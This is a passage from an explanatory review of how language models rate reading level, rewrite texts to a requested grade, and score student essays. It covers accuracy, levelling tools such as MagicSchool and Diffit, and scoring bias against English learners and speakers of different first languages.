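There seem to be no good measurements of this effect on reading-level ratings. The closest evidence concerns text that a model writes. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025) simulated long conversations with a tutor told to write at A1, B1 or C1 level, and the differences between the levels shrank as the conversations went on. Some researchers who study repeated marking design their experiments to avoid the effect. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes marking the same exam papers twice, in separate sessions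 one week apart. The gap was meant to require a new session without leaving time for the model to be updated.

Short texts are harder to rate consistently because they contain less evidence, and a single unusual word is a larger share of it. Matsumura and Arase's models were much less accurate on sentences than on whole documents. Grossman and Chen found that Llama 3.1 70B rated the two sentences as equally easy in 13.6% of the pairs in one collection. A teacher who pastes in only a passage's opening paragraph may therefore get a different rating from a colleague who pastes in the whole passage.

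### A change of model or version

Two models with different training can rank material similarly but place it at different levels. Wang and colleagues' test suggests that if a school's software switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, it would rate many questions "easy" that it had rated harder before.

Even a small difference in severity can matter if there is a cut-off. The three models Zhao and Li tested gave average scores of 2.16, 2.08 and 1.99 on a scale from 0 to 4, and their scores correlated at about 0.9. But when a score of 3 or more counted as correct, GPT accepted 69% of the officially correct answers and Qianwen only 50%.

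### Fixed settings and repeated runs

Using the same model version, prompt and temperature, and starting a new conversation for each text, removes most of the avoidable variation. Learning Commons' *Grade Level Appropriateness*, a tool for checking whether AI-generated text suits a grade band, names the model and temperature its developers used to validate it. This is good practice because the test results apply only to that combination. Even at temperature 0, the marks in Corsi and colleagues' study were not perfectly repeatable, probably because of small differences in how the providers' computers carry out the calculations.

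Fixed settings also don't reduce bias. *Small, Private Language Models as Teammates for Educational Assessment Design* (Jaldi, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that schools could run on their own computers. The models judged test questions about data science, all at temperature 0. Experts rated 75–96% of the questions written by GPT-4 as high quality, depending on the prompt used to write them. Mistral Small 3.2 approved 98–100% of the same questions, Gemma 3 approved 15–24%, and Phi-4 mini approved 0–2%.

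Mistral Small's high agreement with the experts is less impressive given how often it approved questions. For one of the prompts, it matched the experts on 96% of GPT-4's questions, but the experts had approved 96% of them, so a program that approved every question would have matched the experts just as often.

Repeated runs reduce noise but not bias, as in the ecosystem example. *iRULER* (2026) shows this with real essays. Five runs of GPT-4.1 gave similar scores for language quality, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The average of the five runs reached only 0.66 on a similar measure of agreement with expert scores.

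Spreading a fixed number of runs across different prompts and models may be better than repeating one prompt on one model. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows how to compare these options using generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. Using artificial data, Kishore estimated a reliability of 0.74 for one run of one prompt on one model. Five runs of that prompt on that model raised it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. These figures depend on the amounts of variation Kishore put into the data, so a different mix could be better for another task.

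Kishore also built in a bias that made the models reward longer answers. The reliability and agreement figures all looked good despite this bias, which appeared only when Kishore checked whether the gap between model and human scores grew with answer length.

### Panels of models and stated confidence

A panel of different models can cancel out errors specific to one model, but not errors they all share. Corsi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with an expected 19% if their errors were independent. All three marked weak work too high and strong work too low. After the researchers controlled for the human mark, the errors of any two models still correlated at 0.74 to 0.78.

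A short calculation shows how much this limits a panel. If k models make errors of equal size and each pair of errors has correlation r, averaging multiplies the typical error by

√(r + (1 − r)/k)

For three models with independent errors (r = 0), the result is 0.58, a reduction of 42%. With r = 0.76, it is 0.92, a reduction of only 8%.

The weighted average of the three models was no more accurate than the best single model at any of the three universities. Zhao and Li's average of three models also did no better than GPT alone. A panel can still help a school that may not know which model suits its material, because the best model differed between universities. But the models agreed with one another most at the university where they matched the human marks least well, so a unanimous panel is poor evidence that a mark is right.

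Comparing ratings with reference ratings works better for correcting a constant bias. The researchers used a separate set of human-marked assignments to calculate a correction of 3.9 points. Adding it to all of Claude's marks cut their average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. When the researchers also stretched the marks to undo their compression into a narrow range, the error rose to 7.6 points because stretching magnified the mistakes on individual assignments.

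A model's stated confidence is an uncertain guide to which ratings to check. It was somewhat informative in Grossman and Chen's tests, but Corsi and colleagues found it uninformative for their models and left it out of their analysis. After testing it on similar material, a developer might use it to decide which ratings a teacher should check first, but ratings given with high confidence still need checking.

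### How much people disagree

Teachers and trained raters also disagree with each other, often more than two runs of the same model do. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) used 631 German students' answers to economics and medicine questions, each scored by two to five trained raters. The raters reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on only 5 of the 31 economics criteria and 32 of the 72 medical ones. For coherence, scored from 0 to 3, all the raters of an answer chose the same score between 8% and 52% of the time, depending on the task. They agreed more on students' overall scores (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57 to 0.75), partly because disagreements on single criteria averaged out.

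Baumartz and colleagues then replaced one person at a time with a model. For 91 of the 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt kept the group's agreement as high as before. But this is a best case, since only about 15% of the replacements in the main analysis avoided lowering agreement. With dozens of combinations for each criterion, some would probably succeed by chance. Replacing a person who often disagreed with the others could also raise agreement without making the scores more accurate. Their "ensemble" mainly consists of choosing the best model for each criterion, and a school would need human scores for its own tasks to do that.

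Comparing disagreement between teachers with one model's consistency over repeated runs would be unfair to the teachers, because repeated runs are more like one teacher marking the same essay twice. A fairer comparison would be between two teachers and two different models, though different models agree partly because they share errors.

The fairest test is whether a model agrees with a person about as well as another person would. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier studies of UK university marking in which two markers' scores usually correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93. The three models' rank correlations with the human marks were within that range at Cambridge (0.58 to 0.67) but below it at Nottingham (0.43 to 0.46) and Manchester Metropolitan (0.34 to 0.43). Each assignment had only one final human mark, so some of the apparent error at all three universities may come from the human markers.

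## Rewriting text to a requested reading level

A teacher who finds the ecosystem passage too hard for one student can ask a chatbot to "write this for grade 3". This is levelling, which means rewriting or generating a text to fit a requested reading level. The model has to judge what a third-grader can read and whether the new version is easy enough, but the teacher gets back only a passage, with no rating to compare with a Lexile measure or a colleague's opinion. The teacher will probably file the passage under grade 3, but unless someone measures it, that label shows only which level was requested.

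Many teachers now use such tools. *More Kids Are Learning to Read on AI-Generated Text* (Schwartz, 2026), an August article in the trade newspaper Education Week, reports that over the past year more than 180,000 educators used the Text Rewriter from MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. At least 100,000 use Project Read, which writes practice passages for beginning readers. The companies supplied both figures, which don't measure how many of the passages reached students.

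Martinez Claeys, Ribeiro and colleagues at Stanford University partnered with MagicSchool, which supplied the data, for *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool*. The study covers about 87,000 US educators who were among the platform's most active 5% between May 2023 and November 2025. The Text Rewriter was one of their two most-used tools, out of more than 80, and elementary teachers used it more than MagicSchool's general chatbot. The Text Rewriter doesn't require a grade level, so a teacher can just ask for an easier version, which leaves no target level to check the result against.

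### Whether the text reaches the requested grade

*Using AI-Generated Text in Reading Class?* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Linling Shen of the University of Texas at Austin and colleagues. They tested six tools, which included several versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and Diffit, the only one designed for teachers. The researchers asked for passages at grade 3 and grade 9. At both levels, the text was several grades too hard, according to both Lexile and Coh-Metrix.

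Shen told Education Week in 2026 that newer models are more accurate, though Schwartz gives no figures. Shen's prompts now set many constraints, including the grade, how often certain words should appear and which words to define. The models take longer to answer these prompts, but the results are much better than with the one-line request a busy teacher is more likely to type.

*Evaluating GenAI for Simplifying Texts for Education* (Day, Cirica and colleagues, 2025) tested how far language models can lower the reading level of a hard text. Two experienced educators wrote 60 passages of about 300 words at a grade 12 level, and three models from 2024 rewrote each one for grades 8, 6 and 4. The table shows the average Flesch-Kincaid grade of the rewrites with a plain prompt. The targets are the middle of each grade.

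| Model | Target 4.5 | Target 6.5 | Target 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 6.3 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5.4 | 6.9 | 7.9 |

The lowest and highest targets are four grades apart, but GPT-4 Turbo's versions differ by only about one and a half grades. This resembles the range compression in models' ratings. A teacher who made three versions for three reading groups would have handed out texts that were much more alike than intended, and the weakest readers would have had the version furthest from its target. Compression can't explain Shen's results, though, because those texts were also too hard at grade 9. Shen's team also asked for new passages and used different measures.

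Many passages can miss the target grade even when the average is close to it. GPT-4 Turbo's grade 8 versions averaged 8.4, with a standard deviation of 1.26 grades. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 31% of the passages fell between 8.0 and 9.0.

Newer models still seem to miss the requested level often when given a single prompt. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash each write 38 passages at five levels of difficulty. Only 21% to 32% fell in the requested band, although most bands were two grades wide. The study measured difficulty by averaging four readability formulas. Its easiest band covered grades 6 to 8, so it provides little evidence about writing for a third-grader. All three models are also small, fast versions of their makers'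 models.

### The MagicSchool test

The best-known figures for a commercial product concern MagicSchool's generator of informational texts. They come from *How we evaluate and improve grade-level alignment in MagicSchool* (Rohlfs and O'Keefe, 2026), the company's reply to an outside test. Rohlfs and O'Keefe, who both work for MagicSchool, do not name the tester, so readers can't easily compare their summary of the test with the original.

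The tester gave the generator 100 prompts for grade 3 material and reported that 66% of the resulting texts were at grade level. The reported rate was 87% for the 60 social studies texts and 35% for the 40 science texts. With so few science texts, the true rate for science could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 50%, but the gap between the subjects is too big to be chance.

Rohlfs and O'Keefe attribute the poor science result to the specialised vocabulary that the curriculum requires. The texts may really have been too hard, or the evaluator, a language model working from a rubric, may have marked them down for words the lesson was meant to teach. GPT-4o seemed to make this mistake with Russian textbooks on music and informatics. The published percentages don't show which explanation is correct, and only the first would be a fault in the generator.

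MagicSchool then ran about 12,000 of its own evaluations on nine tools. It reports on-grade rates of 70% to 100% for its other student-facing tools, and says texts above the target were usually only one grade band too high. Learning Commons, which developed the rubric, uses bands such as grades 2–3 and 4–5, so a text one band too high for a third-grader would be meant for grade 4 or 5.

The number of evaluations is less impressive than it looks. If the 100 original cases went through nine tools with three kinds of prompt, that makes 2,700 combinations, and the rest were repeat runs, which help measure how much the output varies but don't add new topics. In their reply, Rohlfs and O'Keefe also call the original finding "directionally correct" and say that the generator was one of the weaker tools in their own test too. The better results of other tools are therefore little reassurance to a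 teacher who uses that generator for grade 3 science.

### When one formula sets the target and checks the result

The most reliable way to reach a requested reading level is to have a program measure each draft and return it for revision until it matches. In Day and colleagues' system, one copy of GPT-4 rewrote the passage, a calculator worked out its Flesch-Kincaid grade, and a second copy suggested changes. The grade 8 versions averaged 8.49 against a target of 8.5, with a standard deviation of 0.045. The grade 4 versions still averaged too high, at 5.3.

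Zhou and colleagues went further and had a program, rather than the model, decide which edits to keep. The program averages the scores from the four formulas, asks the model to replace words or restructure sentences, and accepts an edit only if it moves the average closer to the target and keeps enough of the content. This method put 92.5% to 98.8% of passages in the right band, usually within two rounds. The figures aren't strictly comparable with those for the single prompts, because the program started from existing passages and the single prompts had asked for new ones. But the two models tested both ways improved just as sharply.

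Zhou and colleagues state that this shows control over a score, not over how hard people find the text. The formula defines "grade 8", and the program uses it both to choose which drafts to change and to approve the final one. The process uses no information about students, so the program can't detect when the formula misjudges a passage, and these errors don't lower its success rate. It will accept a split sentence like the one in the river example as readily as a real simplification.

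Adding more formulas only partly solves the problem. In *Classroom AI*, Oh, Whang and colleagues (2026) found that answers to prompts such as "Answer for 3rd graders" were consistently too hard. They trained six versions of GPT-4o mini to answer questions for different grade bands, using seven formulas to assign the training answers to bands. When they scored the trained models with the same seven formulas, the models hit the intended band 36 percentage points more often than prompting did. They also checked the results with an eighth formula that they had not used in training, but it relies on sentence length and word length, as several of the others do, so it could easily share their mistakes.

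Their survey of 208 people is better evidence because it doesn't rely on the formulas. Participants who ranked six answers to a question by grade put about 88% of pairs in the intended order (Kendall's tau of 0.76). All of them had finished high school, however, and most were university students guessing what children would understand. One participant gave the lowest score to a clearly worded answer about part of a computer network, reasoning that young children would struggle with the concept itself. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully deal with this kind of difficulty.

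MagicSchool's solution has a milder form of the same problem. After its tests, the company instructed its tools to write 8–10 words per sentence for kindergarten to grade 2 and 12–15 for grades 3 to 5, and to limit long words. Learning Commons' evaluator relies partly on the Flesch-Kincaid grade, so these rules should improve the results whether or not they make the science clearer.

### What levelling can remove

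The loss of subject vocabulary is the easiest to count. The educators who wrote the passages for Day and colleagues marked about 15 keywords per passage that every version should keep. In a lesson on ancient Egypt, for example, students may need the word "hieroglyphic" for the test at the end of the unit, and a version that uses "symbol" instead doesn't prepare them. With a plain prompt, the models kept 56% to 63% of the keywords, so a typical passage lost about six. Listing the keywords in the prompt raised the share to between 73% and 81%.

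But keeping the vocabulary can raise the score again. The average grade of Claude 3 Opus's grade 8 versions rose from 7.9 to 9.9 when the model had the keyword list. GPT-4 Turbo's average did not rise, but across all the rewrites, those that kept more keywords tended to have higher Flesch-Kincaid grades. A teacher might reasonably prefer a version that keeps a hard word and explains it, even if it misses the target grade.

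Rewriting also loses more meaning when the change in reading level is large. Day and colleagues used an automated similarity measure to compare GPT-4 Turbo's versions with the originals, and the grade 4 versions were the least similar. Some tools also make the text much shorter. In an earlier study that Day and colleagues describe, models cut 825-word passages to as few as 350 words.

Changes in how sentences connect are harder to notice. *Simplifying Middle-Grade Texts Using AI Extensions*, a conference paper from April 2026, examined 150 grade 8 texts that the browser extension Brisk Teaching had rewritten for grades 6 and 4. The rewritten texts were simpler in that they used more concrete words, used words that children learn earlier, and had fewer words before the main verb. But referential cohesion fell, meaning that neighbouring sentences shared fewer words and ideas.

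In an invented example, the sentences "Frogs eat insects. Without frogs, the insects multiply" repeat both nouns. "Frogs eat insects. Without them, they multiply" is shorter, but the reader has to work out which animal each pronoun means. Shen has noticed this overuse of pronouns in AI-written passages. McNamara and colleagues' experiment with readers who knew little about the topic suggests that the students most likely to receive a levelled text are often the ones who most need the repetition. The Brisk study measured only the texts, not how much the loss affected comprehension.

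Levelling doesn't always remove causal links. The Brisk versions had more causal verbs than the originals. In *AI and Reading Comprehension*, Shanahan (2026) had ChatGPT rewrite a page of *Little House on the Prairie* for grades 3 and 4, and ChatGPT added a "because" to explain why the wild animals were leaving.

The same page also shows that rewriting can remove too much. In the original, the family drives away and leaves the house "lonely and empty in the clearing among the big trees". ChatGPT wrote, "They drove away and never came back." The sentence's Flesch-Kincaid grade level falls from about 9.5 to 2.3. Shanahan points out that a teacher can ask far less about the new sentence. The rewrite includes some of the missing information elsewhere, such as where the house was, but loses the feeling of the abandoned house.

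A smaller change on that page is arguably worse. In the original, Laura hears "an ax which was not Pa's ax", a sign that neighbours have moved in. In the rewrite, she hears axes chopping "trees that did not belong to Pa". The new sentence is easy to read but changes the meaning, and a teacher would probably miss this without comparing the two versions line by line.

Software would probably miss it too. Zhou and colleagues' program checks how many of the original's names, numbers and keywords survive:

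content score = 0.45 × share of names + 0.35 × share of numbers + 0.20 × share of keywords

The basic pass mark is 0.72. A draft that kept every name and number but none of the keywords would score 0.80 and pass, unless it was one of the edits for which the program requires 0.85. Scores in the tests were much higher, averaging 0.92 to 0.93. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the check only detects missing content. It would not catch a draft that changed "frogs eat insects" to "insects eat frogs", because the keywords are the same.

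### Whether readers understand more

The largest test with readers found a small benefit. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, a Google study, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 adults to read original texts, versions simplified by Gemini, or both. When they could see the text, readers of the originals answered 44.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and readers of the simplified versions answered 48.2%. The gain was about the same when people answered from memory.

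The benefit was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles, 5.5 for finance and 3.5 for law. Readers gained most on questions that few people could answer from the original text.

This study avoids the circularity described above. Gemini models rated the drafts during development, over 824 rounds of changes to the prompt, but the final test was whether people could answer questions. The researchers wrote those questions without seeing the simplified versions, so dropping an important fact would have lowered readers' scores. The system was also designed to preserve information, unlike a one-line request for a grade 3 version. The study tested careful simplification on adults who spoke English as a first or primary language, so it doesn't show what a levelling tool does for a ten-year-old.

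Results for people reading in a second language are less encouraging. *Comprehensibility of AI-generated and human simplified texts for L2 learners* (Murphy Odo, 2025) compared an original passage with two simplified versions, one by experts and one by AI. After accounting for readers' familiarity with the topic, neither version was easier to understand than the original. Since the experts' version didn't help either, the result may be due more to simplification in general, or to that passage, than to AI.

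*Evaluating Readability of LLM-Simplified Texts Using Human Judgments and Automated Metrics* (Ichidate, Dai and Ogata) studied Japanese engineering students reading English. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the texts to a target score on the Flesch reading-ease scale, where higher means easier, and the average score rose from 46 to 63. The score had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how suitable the students found the sentence length. Students tended to find the vocabulary less suitable when a text had a larger share of uncommon words (a correlation of −0.41). With only 16 students, neither correlation is reliable. Experts' ratings of the vocabulary showed the same pattern more clearly, so replacing rare words may help more than shortening sentences.

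Shanahan, a reading researcher, reviews the wider evidence and concludes that AI can lower a text's estimated grade, but that it is unclear whether this makes the text easier to comprehend. No published study seems to have tested whether primary-school children understand AI-levelled passages better than the originals. Shanahan also has strong views on whether students should get easier texts at all.

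### What teachers gain

The benefits teachers report are mostly saved time and a larger supply of texts. Julie Highsmith, a first-grade teacher in Florida whom Schwartz interviewed, uses a phonics programme that comes with only two decodable texts per lesson. Decodable texts are short passages built from letter-sound patterns students have already learned. With Project Read, she can get as many as she wants, matched to the lesson, and she estimates that 75% to 80% of the decodable texts her students read are now AI-generated.

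Decodable text is in some ways better suited to software than grade levels are, because a program can check every word against the list of patterns the class has covered. That list is the actual requirement, whereas sentence length only approximates difficulty. But Highsmith found that general chatbots often included patterns her students hadn't learned. The passages in Shen's study did contain the requested patterns, but they often sounded unnatural and included long words. Still, the alternative may be no connected text at all. The psycholinguist Maryellen MacDonald told Schwartz that where schools have few decodable books, getting children to read more text this way is probably a short-term win.

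Jean Gunderson, who teaches struggling readers in South Dakota, used to stay up until midnight writing simpler passages herself. She now uses Diffit for students in grades 4 to 6 and calls the results "pretty good". But she has seen it replace words with simpler ones that had a different connotation. It also once generated a question about why a character disliked playing soccer, when he hadn't played soccer in the story.

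Another teacher, Shuller, had a worse experience with Diffit. In *We Must Stop Using AI to ‘Level-Down’ Our Students*, Shuller describes using it for a student with dyslexia and ADHD, who showed no interest and didn't remember the content from one session to the next. One student's experience isn't enough to judge whether the tool works. The colleague who recommended Diffit to Shuller also suggested using it to turn each chapter of *All Quiet on the Western Front* into a third-grade summary, which is a much bigger change than Gunderson describes.

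Gunderson catches the errors because she has years of experience, and she thinks newer teachers might struggle to. Robbie Torney of the non-profit Common Sense Media made the same point to Education Week (2025), recalling that as a novice teacher he "was not aware of" what he didn't know. Some products now do part of the checking. According to Learning Commons (2026), Eduaide, a planning tool for teachers, has added Learning Commons' evaluator so that teachers get feedback on a text's level along with the text. Teachers can then see how difficult the text was judged to be, but somebody still has to compare the new passage with the old one to see what is missing.

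## Scoring students' writing and bias between student groups

A placement depends on the student's level as much as on the text's. Instead of using a reading test, the teacher's program might ask the student to write a paragraph about ponds, mark it, and use the mark to choose the next passage. Marking student writing with software is called automated essay scoring. If the mark is too low, the student gets a passage that is too easy, even if the program has rated every passage correctly. Some of these errors affect particular groups more than others, such as students who write in a second language.

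### From rubric to score

Most essay scoring follows a rubric, a guide that lists what to judge and describes the work that earns each score. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) used a rubric with six traits: development of ideas, organisation, style, sentence fluency, word choice, and conventions such as spelling. Each trait earns 1 to 5 points, so the total ranges from 6 to 30. US third and fourth graders wrote the 541 essays, which were about national parks or crabs.

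Huang and Wilson had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 score the essays one at a time. The basic request contained the essay, the writing task and the rubric, and told the model to reason step by step about how the rubric applied before scoring. A fuller request also told the model to act as a rater familiar with third and fourth graders' writing, and included five sample essays with their scores. The samples help because raters have to interpret the rubric, and a paragraph that counts as well organised for a nine-year-old may not for a university student.

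Other programs learn the standard from many scored essays. PEG, a commercial system which dates from 1966, now combines more than 800 measured features of the writing with what it has learned from past student essays.

When a model scores all the traits in one reply, a high or low score on one can shift the others in the same direction, which is called the halo effect. A teacher who used the organisation score to choose exercises might then be responding to the student's spelling. In a test of six cheap models, Sunkavalli (2026, *LLM Judges as Raters*) roughly halved this effect by asking for each trait's score in a separate request. Trained human raters show the effect too, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that it was worse in the models.

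### Quadratic weighted kappa

The usual measure of agreement between a program and a human marker is quadratic weighted kappa. It squares the gap between the two scores for each essay, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. It then compares the total with what chance would produce:

kappa = 1 − (total of the squared gaps) / (average total after shuffling one set of scores)

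A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this invented example, a teacher and two programs score six essays:

| Essay | Teacher | Bunched program | Severe program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| *Total of squared gaps* | | 2 | 6 |
| *Average total after shuffling* | | 7 | 17 |
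| *Kappa* | | 0.71 | 0.65 |

For the bunched program, kappa is 1 − 2/7, or 0.71. The severe program gets every score wrong but still has a kappa of 0.65, because it keeps the essays in the right order and is never off by more than a point.

In Huang and Wilson's study, replacing the basic request with the fuller one raised kappa for the total score from 0.46 to 0.72 for GPT-4o, from 0.43 to 0.60 for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.69 for Claude. PEG did slightly better, at 0.76, and a second human rater reached 0.91, although that figure comes from only 57 essays.

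### Severe, lenient and bunched marks

Kappa combines severity and bunching in one number, but the two faults hurt different students. Sunkavalli measured severity by having 12 models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which are scored from 0 to 1000. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them. Yet the correlation with human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 models, so a school that chose a model by correlation alone would not have seen this difference.

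Sunkavalli also tested 11 of the models on 1,400 US essays from four writing tasks. Every model was harsher than the trained raters on every task, by 12% to 31% of the scale on average. The two human raters differed from each other by about 1%. The models' order from harshest to most lenient changed considerably when Sunkavalli reworded the English rubric, so it may not hold for another school's instructions.

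Harsh marking matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays, 56% of all essays passed on the human marks but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-marked essays to estimate how harsh the model was and corrected its marks by that amount. After the correction, only 10% of essays wrongly failed, but 16% passed despite having failed on the human marks. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also recommends correcting a model's overall harshness or leniency before trying anything that takes more resources. The correction is clearly worth making, but in Sunkavalli's test it left about one essay in four on the wrong side of the pass mark.

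Harsh marking can also affect groups unequally even when it lowers every essay's score by the same amount. Suppose 30% of one group's essays pass by less than 50 points, compared with 10% of another's. Marking every essay 50 points lower would fail all of these essays, affecting three times as large a share of the first group. Lenient marking can harm students who need extra help, because they may score too well to get it.

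When marks bunch toward the middle, strong writers may miss an advanced course and weak writers' problems are hidden. In the Brazilian test, the models' marks averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. Part of that pattern is regression to the mean. An essay is in the top fifth partly because its human marker was generous, so almost any second marker would give it a lower mark.

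The US essays allowed a better check because each had two human raters. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first rater's scores and compared the models' scores with the second rater's. The bunching remained on two of the four writing tasks, disappeared on a third, and reversed on the fourth, which asked for long stories. Corsi and colleagues found bunching in newer models too. It is therefore common, but a school can't assume that its own marks have it.

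### When a gap between groups is bias

A scoring program is biased if it gives different average scores to groups of students whose work is equally good. A gap in average scores alone doesn't prove bias. In a public collection of essays from the TOEFL, an English test for people who speak other languages, human raters put 61% of the essays by German speakers in the top band and 17% of those by Japanese speakers. The two groups may have differed in how well they wrote English, so a program that reproduced this gap wouldn't necessarily be biased. A program that gave both groups the same average score might be.

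To check a scoring program for bias, researchers compare its scores for students from different groups whose work received the same human score. But human raters can be biased, and a program that copies their bias will pass this test. If raters of a science test mark English learners down for their grammar, a program trained on those scores will probably do the same, and the comparison will show no gap. Baumartz and colleagues cite a study in which scoring programs performed better when the researchers first removed rater bias from the training scores.

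Human scores also contain random error, which can make a fair program look biased. Suppose one group's essays average 3 and another's average 4, and 80% of the variation in human scores within each group reflects real quality. Take students from both groups whose essays received a 3.5. The best estimate of an essay's real quality moves a fifth of the way back towards its group's average:

- In the first group, 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.4.
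- In the second group, 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.6.

A program that measured quality perfectly would show a gap of 0.2 points between students with identical human scores. The researchers would need a second human score for each essay, or a good estimate of the random error, to distinguish this gap from bias.

### First language and TOEFL essays

The largest recent study of first-language bias has this difficulty. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, trained Google's Gemma 3 27B on 480 scored essays and then used it to score 12,100 others, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. Test takers wrote those 12,100 essays for the TOEFL in 2006 and 2007. The public data give only a low, medium or high band for each essay, based on scores from at least two trained raters. Gemma's band matched the human-derived one for 78% of the essays, with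 a kappa of 0.70, although none of the eight essay topics had appeared in its training.

Gayed then compared Gemma's exact scores for essays that human raters had placed in the same band. The offset in the table is how far a group's scores were from the band's average, in standard deviations.

| First language | Human raters put in high band | Gemma's offset | High-band essays that Gemma also rated high |
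|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 | 86% |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 | 80% |
| French | 42% | +0.32 | 79% |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 | 75% |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 | 74% |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 | 69% |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 | 71% |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 | 57% |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 | 58% |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 | 59% |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 | 52% |

On the 5-point scale, essays by speakers of the four European languages scored higher than those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was about a third of a point among medium-band essays, slightly less among high-band ones (0.30) and smallest among low-band ones (0.21). If an advanced course admitted only high-band writers, relying on Gemma's scores would have excluded nearly half of the qualified Japanese speakers and one in seven of the qualified German speakers.

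The training essays don't seem to explain the pattern. They included about as many by Korean speakers (56) as by Spanish speakers (52), but the two groups' offsets went in opposite directions.

Gayed considers two other explanations. Gemma's scores may depend on features of the writing that come from the student's first language and shouldn't affect the score. Or the essays may differ in quality within each band, since the medium band, for example, covers scores from 2.5 to 3.5. The table gives some support to the second explanation. Ranking the groups by offset gives almost the same order as ranking them by the share of their essays that human raters put in the high band, with a rank correlation of 0.96. A group with many high-band essays will probably also have medium essays near the top of the medium band, and a fair program would score those higher.

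That doesn't rule out bias in Gemma, since a biased program could produce the same order. Gayed describes an earlier study in which a trained GPT-3.5 also scored German speakers most generously. The raters' exact scores would help settle the question, but they aren't public. Gayed did not test a remedy, and correcting the offsets now could make the scores less accurate if the differences in quality are real.

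### English learners in US schools

Huang and Wilson used three tests to check for bias in how programs scored essays by English learners and other students, and the results depended on the test. All the programs agreed less well with human raters on English learners' essays. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67 for English learners and 0.74 for other students with GPT-4o, 0.61 and 0.71 with Claude, 0.54 and 0.63 with Gemini, and 0.69 and 0.80 with PEG. Kappa also falls when a group's scores vary less, so these gaps alone don't prove that the programs made bigger mistakes on English learners' essays.

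The first two tests measured the size of the errors. PEG's errors were significantly larger for English learners, by about 0.7 points on the 6-to-30 scale, while the three language models showed no significant difference in their total scores. The third test was whether knowing that a student was an English learner helped predict the error once the human score was known. It did not help significantly for PEG. It did for the language models, but it explained only 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in their errors. Because the tests disagree, a vendor could truthfully report no significant bias for either kind of program by choosing which test to use.

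A program that learns from past scores can also widen a gap that was already there. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, studied this in short answers from California's grade 8 science test, which human raters score 0, 1 or 2. Their scoring program used BERT, a small language model. They measured how much the program changed the gap in full marks:

bias amplification = gap in the program's scores − gap in the human scores

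Here the gap is the share of other students who get full marks minus the share of English learners who do. If human raters give full marks to 25% of other students and 5% of English learners, the gap is 20 percentage points. If the program gives full marks to 25.5% and 4.3%, the gap is 21.2 points, and the amplification is the difference between the two gaps, 1.2 points.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples. Training reduces the average error over all answers, so a small group has little influence. The researchers trained the program on about 1,400 answers per question. On a typical question, about 200 of those would come from English learners, and only seven or eight of those 200 would have full marks. The program may therefore learn to associate full marks with the way other students write.

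Amplification was small but positive on all five questions, ranging from 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points and averaging 1.2. If all of it came from English learners losing full marks, about 360 out of 30,000 learners would lose them on each question. The measure takes the human scores as given, so it would miss any bias the raters had introduced.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o take the scientific content of a full-mark answer by another student and rewrite it in the style of an English learner's answer. A second program discarded rewrites that looked artificial, and 20 of the rest were added to the training data for each question. Average amplification dropped from 1.2 to about 0.7 points, falling on four of the five questions and rising slightly on the other. Overall accuracy barely changed. Adding 20 real answers by high-scoring English learners instead reduced the average to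 0.9, but results varied so much between training runs that it's unclear whether the rewrites work better than real answers. Copying the existing answers hardly helped.

This approach suits science questions, where the content can in principle be separated from the language, but it would make less sense for an essay meant to test writing. It also relies on a language model to represent how a group writes. Educational Testing Service tried something similar with race in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, and found that the racial mix inferred from essays by GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not closely match the actual one.

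### Writing style, dialect and race

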